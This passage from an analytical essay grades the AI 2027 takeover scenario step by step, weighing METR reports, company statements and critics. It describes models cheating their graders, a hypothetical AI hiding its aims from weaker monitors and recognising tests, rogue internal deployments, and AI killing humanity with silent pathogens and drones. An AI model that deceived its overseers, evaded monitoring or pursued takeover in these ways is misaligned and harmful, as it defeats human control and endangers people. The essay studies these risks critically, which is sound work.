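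Many readers assumed that the story was derived from the mathematical model. A fair assessor should give the date some weight as the judgment of a forecaster with a good record on AI, but shouldn't count the model as independent support for it.

### Do the citations hold up?

One critic complained that *AI 2027* repeatedly cites research that doesn't support its text, and gave an example that anyone can check. In the story, the jump to Agent-3 comes partly from a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Researchers let a model spend far more computing power than usual on a problem, train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and repeat the process. *AI 2027* says that self-improvement "for general intelligence" had already seen minor successes, and links to an early paper on the method that Paul Christiano co-wrote.

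The complaint about this link is right. That paper tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a simple program in place of the human who would normally guide it. It left real-world tasks to future work. The results show that the method can run, but they give no evidence about general intelligence.

This one case isn't enough to support the wider charge of repeated misrepresentation. The same passage correctly cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a success of the method. Its claim that the method will extend to tasks without clear right answers is a prediction about 2027, and the text presents it as one. For the assessment sheet, it's enough to give step 3 no credit for the paper.

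### Steps 1 to 3 since publication

Early progress was slightly slower than the scenario predicted. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would solve 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best models reached about 75 percent that August. Most of the evidence on the first three steps comes from 2026.

In May METR (2026) was still dissatisfied with the evidence companies could offer. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff on how they used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had reason to distrust such surveys, because in its own 2025 trial experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

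Better evidence was available by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement around the end of 2026. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If METR is right, Anthropic was at or a little ahead of that in October. The comparison is loose because the 2024–25 baseline already included some help from AI, and because a better score on well-specified tasks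 isn't the same as better research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can repeat the check.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported that same month that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

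The reports from Anthropic and Google could both be accurate, since one company may be ahead of the other. Google's report is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's remark, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he was using the term more loosely. An interview remark deserves less weight than a report with figures, even from someone so senior. The 88 percent is the most useful published number on step 1, because it measures how far a leading company still is from coding without people.

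The authors have changed their forecasts several times. Their medians moved later after the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is much the same evidence as METR's, so treating the two as independent would be a mistake.

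Steps 1 and 2 have gained support since publication, and the date looks more plausible than it did when titotal criticized it. Step 3 has gained less. By September 2027 in the story, algorithms improve 50 times as fast, which under the scenario's rule makes overall progress about 25 times as fast. A measured twofold speedup is evidence that the feedback has begun, but it is weak evidence on whether the speedup would reach 25 times or level off at three when computing power ran short.

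### Steps 4 and 5

Step 4 contains two claims, which deserve separate rows. The first is that AI systems end up with aims their makers didn't intend. AI 2027 could already cite OpenAI models that cheated their graders and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning, and the attack on Hugging Face came later. The second is that nobody proves it in time. In the story, Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and the models monitoring it are less capable.

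METR's *Progress Report* (2026) has the most relevant evidence on the second claim. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Agent-4 has to do much more. It has to hide its aims for months while it designs its successor, and nobody has seen an AI do anything close to that.

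The concealment in the story also depends on a technical change. Today's models mostly write out their reasoning in words, but from March 2027 OpenBrain's models think in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if AI still reasons in honest English when it takes over research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Readers can watch for that change, and it's one of the few places where the scenario states in advance what would count against it.

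On step 5, the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* suggests that its authors thought the decision could go either way, and their other ending begins with the opposite decision. Some events since then fit the race they described. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. But the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies are now competing for the lead, whereas *AI 2027* had one American company far ahead. It explores a version with two strong competitors a month behind. Closer competition makes it harder for anyone to stop, but it also means that one hostile system might face several others of nearly equal ability.

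### The lethal step

In AI 2027, people lose control well before anybody dies. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which they could have kept it, and by 2029 everyone knows that AI could overpower them. The killing therefore adds extinction to a scenario in which people have already lost control permanently. It takes up only a few sentences, which contain four separate claims.

**Robots can replace the people who keep AI running.** In AI 2027, the robot economy makes a million robots a month by the end of 2028 and doubles in about a year. At that rate there would be around 50 million robots by mid-2030, or one for every 70 people who now have a job. Trade with the human economy would add some. Robots wouldn't have to grow food or run schools, so this number doesn't rule out the replacement. AI 2027 justifies the growth rate by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight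 in cars in less than a year, but the factory's weight doesn't include the mines, steelworks and chip plants it depends on.

**Pathogens silently infect almost everyone.** This step avoids RAND's main obstacle to extinction by disease, which was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. Nobody isolates from an infection without symptoms. Silent spread is also real, since most people who catch polio never notice. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, where everybody mixes with everybody, the share of people who escape infection is roughly e^(−*R*), where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. If *R* were 5, about 58 million people would escape. If it were 15, as for measles, only about 2,500 would. Several pathogens at once would leave fewer still, though people in places that no carrier visits would escape them all. But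 the scenario doesn't include a named pathogen that spreads this well and causes no symptoms until its maker chooses.

**A chemical spray then kills people within hours.** This claim is only an assertion, because AI 2027 doesn't specify the chemical, the dose, or how the spray reaches billions of people indoors before the first deaths warn the rest.

**Drones kill the survivors.** Armed drones exist, but whether they could find everyone depends on how many people are left, and therefore on the previous two claims.

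Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he wrote that "bio doom is far from the slam-dunk" the scenario describes. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

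Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that by then there is no friendly second-strongest AI. Every leading system is misaligned, and the ones that people rely on for defence would quietly do that work badly. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. The companies now look closer to meeting the first condition than they did in the story, but nobody knows whether any meets the second. He also conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the story, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. So even the lead author doesn't defend the ending as written, but he does maintain that people would be in a terrible position by then, whatever the method.

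When CNN asked Larsen about the method in September 2026, he defended a different one, in which an AI tricks someone into making a virus. In the story, which Scripps News carried, he pointed out that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't need to trick anyone, because governments have handed over the factories by then. His answer helps explain how an AI without robots might get a pathogen made, but it doesn't support the claim that Xing and others doubted, that the pathogen would kill everyone.

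Surveys of experts don't fill the gap either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and another 12 percent to weapons and mass harm. The estimates covered any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, a threshold Hurricane Katrina would meet on damage alone.

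### What the reviewers reviewed

According to AI 2027, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people shaped the scenario, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. This is an unusual amount of consultation for a piece of this kind, but nearly all of it was about the first five steps, and AI 2027 mentions no virologists or epidemiologists among the people consulted.

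The review didn't cover the timeline model either. Lifland says the team sent the model to the people who read the later drafts, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. The team did ask forecasters to review it, but mostly so that they could supply their own values for the inputs, and nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

The best-known endorsement is from Bengio, who highly recommended reading the scenario. He added that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. He endorsed the exercise but gave no view in this endorsement on the date, the model or the ending.

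### The completed sheet

The grades run from 0 for a bare assertion to 4 for a demonstration that independent specialists have checked.

| Step | Field | Grade | Reason | Who has checked it | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does all the coding at a leading company | Software engineering | 3 | AI writes most of the code, but people still steer it | METR, in part | A company that works for months without human programmers |
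| 2. AI does all the AI research | Machine learning | 2 | AI speeds research up, but nobody has shown it running the whole process | METR, at one company | A major advance in which people played no part |
| 3. Progress becomes about 25 times faster | Machine learning, economics | 2 | A worked model with guessed inputs, and a measured factor of about 2 | titotal, who found mistakes | A measured factor of 5, or a speed-up that stalls |
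| 4a. AI acquires aims its makers didn't intend | Alignment | 3 | Models have cheated in training and attacked outside systems | METR and AI companies, for some cases | Evidence that these aims persist in one system over time |
| 4b. Nobody proves it in time | Alignment, security | 2 | Small hidden deployments look possible, and long concealment is untested | METR, for the small ones | Trials in which experts look for a hidden aim that others have planted |
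| 5. A race keeps people from pausing | Political science | 1 | A familiar process, with no way yet to say how strong it would be | Players in the authors' own exercises | A company or government that stops, or refuses to, after a serious warning |
| 6a. Robots replace the people who keep AI running | Robotics, manufacturing | 1 | One rough comparison with car factories | Nobody the authors name | A worked account of the mines, power and chips |
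| 6b. Pathogens silently infect almost everyone | Virology, epidemiology | 1 | Silent spread exists, but the story names no pathogen that fits | RAND studied pathogens in general | A specialist's judgment on whether such a pathogen could exist |
| 6c. A spray kills them within hours | Toxicology | 0 | No substance, dose or means of delivery | Nobody | Any worked account of delivery |
| 6d. Drones kill the survivors | Military robotics | 1 | Drones exist, but nobody has worked out the search | Nobody | An estimate of how many people they would have to find |

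Several of these grades are arguable. A reader who trusts METR's access to Anthropic's data could give step 2 a 3, because speeding up research is a key part of taking it over. A reader who agrees with titotal that the model's inputs are mostly guesses could lower step 3 to a 1. Historians might raise step 5, since they have studied arms races in detail and found that governments often kept building weapons that frightened them. Others would point out that governments have also signed treaties to stop. Someone who thinks the car-factory comparison is close enough could give row 6a a 2.

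Row 6c is unlikely to change much, and a defender of the scenario may say that it doesn't matter. AI 2027 compares its guesses about late 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says it gives specific moves anyway because an abstract claim would have been less useful. Someone who accepts that could replace rows 6b to 6d with a single row, "AI in full control finds some way to kill everyone", and give it a 1, because a system that already ran the factories and armies would have decades to do it and no need to hide. The reader would then need a reason to think that the AI would want to kill everyone. In the story, the joint system, Consensus-1, kills people because they are in the way of its factories. The authors wrote that its aims were a guess and that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have.
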